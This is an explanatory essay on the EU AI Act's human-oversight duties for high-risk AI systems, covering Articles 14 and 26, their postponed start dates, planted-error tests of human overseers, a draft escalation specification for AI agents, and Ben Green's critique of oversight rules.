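As with a robotaxi's question, a second person's check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people who saw the AI's advice from the start accepted about 28% of its wrong answers. Two such people would both accept about 8% of them if their errors were unrelated, but about 16% if half of each person's errors came from face pairs that fool everyone. Trained staff may do better than these participants.

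If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person check disproportionate, they can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, whose mistakes could deprive someone of their liberty.

When police use such software to search recorded material for a particular suspect, Article 26 requires them to escalate the decision to a judge or an administrative authority. They must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are only making a first identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts. If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. The Act sets no deadline for deciding on the request.

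### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed them. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will supervise the rules. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
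|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The rule in the last row creates a large exemption. A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the tool to new private customers for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Software that changes often will lose the exemption sooner, although a provider might delay improvements to keep it.

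The amending law also moved machinery into the group of products, such as cars, that Article 14 does not cover directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What the law leaves open

Articles 14 and 26 settle whether an overseer can override, but little about how overrides should work.

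| Question | Answer in Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
| Must an overseer be able to override the system? | Yes |
| Must an overseer record a reason? | No |
| Must someone answer an escalation within a set time? | No |
| Must anyone show that oversight improves decisions? | Not explicitly |

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A log may record that a clerk changed a result, but not why. Leaving open whether clerks must give a reason is defensible, because requiring a justification removed mostly useless changes in Goodwin's forecasting experiment but probably also discouraged needed ones in Poland's job centres. A single rule for every high-risk system could easily do harm in some of them.

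The lack of a minimum time for oversight is harder to defend. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time for each case, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An office that allows 15 seconds per question could therefore argue that it complies.

The answer on evidence depends on the word "effectively". It could mean only that the system has the right screens, warnings and buttons. It could also mean that oversight actually reduces harm, which is how Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve it:

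- Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits.
- Error detection: a person notices wrong outputs and decides whether to override them.
- Synergy: the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

A stop button helps a human take over from the system, and the power to reverse an output lets them correct its errors. Article 14 does not explicitly require the human and the system together to perform better than either would alone, so oversight that makes a good system's decisions worse might still satisfy the law.

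### Planting errors to test the overseer

Official guidance could settle some of these questions but has not yet done so. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, but not how to oversee them. The amending law requires the Commission's guidelines to cover the requirements themselves too, including Article 14, but sets no date for that part. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA published its guide in December 2025.

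AESIA's guide is not legally binding, but it suggests a useful addition to training against automation bias. In a "forced error mode", the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. Anthropic ran a similar test by putting dangerous commands in permission prompts, and found that its testers caught few of them, which it would not have learned by just warning them about automation bias.

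Suppose an office that grants aid tests its clerks by planting 50 wrong proposals, and they catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The office would have to withdraw each planted error before it affected a family, and plant errors rarely enough that clerks do not start looking for them.

Planted errors also don't show how often clerks override correct proposals, and a clerk who rejected every proposal would catch them all. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and clerks catch 60% of its errors, they prevent 60 mistakes per 1,000 cases. Oversight then reduces mistakes overall only if clerks wrongly override fewer than 60 of the 900 correct proposals, or about 6.7%. The office therefore needs to check a sample of overrides too.

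The Commission could encourage such measurements in the guidance it must publish by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. The guidance must come with a voluntary template, which could include the share of planted errors that overseers caught and the share of sampled overrides that were right.

### A draft specification for escalation

A law can require that people be able to intervene, but engineers still have to decide what the software does while it waits for them. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes a detailed answer for AI agents. Tom Sato submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It works as follows:

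1. A control program, separate from the agent, detects that a person must decide. The agent may have declared that it is unsure, or a policy may require approval for the action.
2. The control program pauses the session. The agent cannot change anything that the program governs until a person decides.
3. The program sends a signed, structured request to a named person. If that person cannot be reached within the time allowed, the request goes to the next one on an ordered list.
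4. The person approves the action, approves it with constraints, redirects the agent, ends the task or defers the decision. (The text describes five kinds of decision, though the table of contents lists a sixth, approval with a payment.)
5. For decisions with serious consequences, the system stores the person's reason for later audits and learning.

In one of Sato's examples, an agent that manages a computer network proposes rerouting traffic during a fault. The change could breach a service commitment to an important customer, which would trigger a duty to notify a regulator. The session pauses, and the engineer on duty allows the agent to reroute only other customers' traffic until the notification has been filed. The engineer's reason goes into the record.

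The design addresses a weakness of channels that depend on the AI to ask. A Waymo car that is confidently wrong sends no question, whereas Sato's control program stops an agent whenever a set condition is met, however confident the agent is. If the agent had expressed no doubt, the program records the mismatch for review, which could help identify the kinds of task on which the agent is overconfident.

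Pausing is not always safe, however, and it requires enough people to answer, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

Sato presents the mechanism as a technical specification for the oversight that Article 14 requires, but it covers only part of the article. Sato's summary of the article leaves out automation bias and the power to disregard or reverse an output. The system would let a tired manager approve every request within seconds, with only "looks fine" recorded as the reason.

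The document is also only an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which has no formal standing. The current revision, the fourth, is dated 10 June 2026 and expires on 10 December unless Sato replaces it. Even an approved standard would only describe how software should behave. To learn whether the pauses and stored reasons improve decisions, someone would have to compare agents with and without them.

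### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

The first problem is that people generally cannot do what oversight policies expect of them. In experiments, they often follow bad advice and override good advice, even when told to use their judgement. The second is that an oversight rule makes a flawed system look safe. A government can adopt an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject because a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, while the agency that bought the system and the company that built it escape much of it.

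Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". AESIA's guide shows how easily responsibility can shift to the operator. One passage assigns final responsibility to people at the provider and the organisation using the system, but the advice on automation bias assigns it to those who interact with the system. A clerk who has a few minutes per case and cannot change the scoring formula is poorly placed to take on that responsibility.

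Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show why it is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

### The reply from the design of the Act

The AI Act requires human oversight in addition to a sound system, not as a substitute for one. Providers must also meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain after those requirements are met. A company cannot avoid these requirements by adding a person. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. By contrast, the EU's older data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision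 in which a person has a real say falls outside that restriction.

The Act also places duties on the organisation itself, which makes it harder to blame everything on a clerk. Removing the power to override would not improve a flawed algorithm. Staff at the child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania did not follow many of the wrong scores produced by a software fault, which would have been impossible if the software had decided alone.

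This answers much of the charge that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, but it does not meet Green's demand for evidence. How far his criticism applies to the Act depends largely on how regulators and courts read "effectively". If they require providers and deployers to show that oversight catches errors, the Act will come close to what Green wants, though without the public vetting. If they accept a training certificate and a stop button, his criticism will apply almost in full.

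### Testing the duty before it applies

Nobody can yet measure how Article 14 affects decisions, because it does not apply until December 2027. In studies of American bail courts, where judges were already free to reject a risk score, overriding the score helped in Dane County, but most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they did so.

The delay leaves time for better tests. By 2 August 2027, each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision, sometimes in real conditions. AESIA developed its guide during Spain's pilot of such a scheme. A sandbox could randomly assign similar offices to different arrangements, such as a plain override button, a button that requires the overseer to give a reason, or regular planted errors with feedback. Reviewers who did not know each office's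 arrangement would then judge the final decisions, including those where the overseer agreed with the AI.
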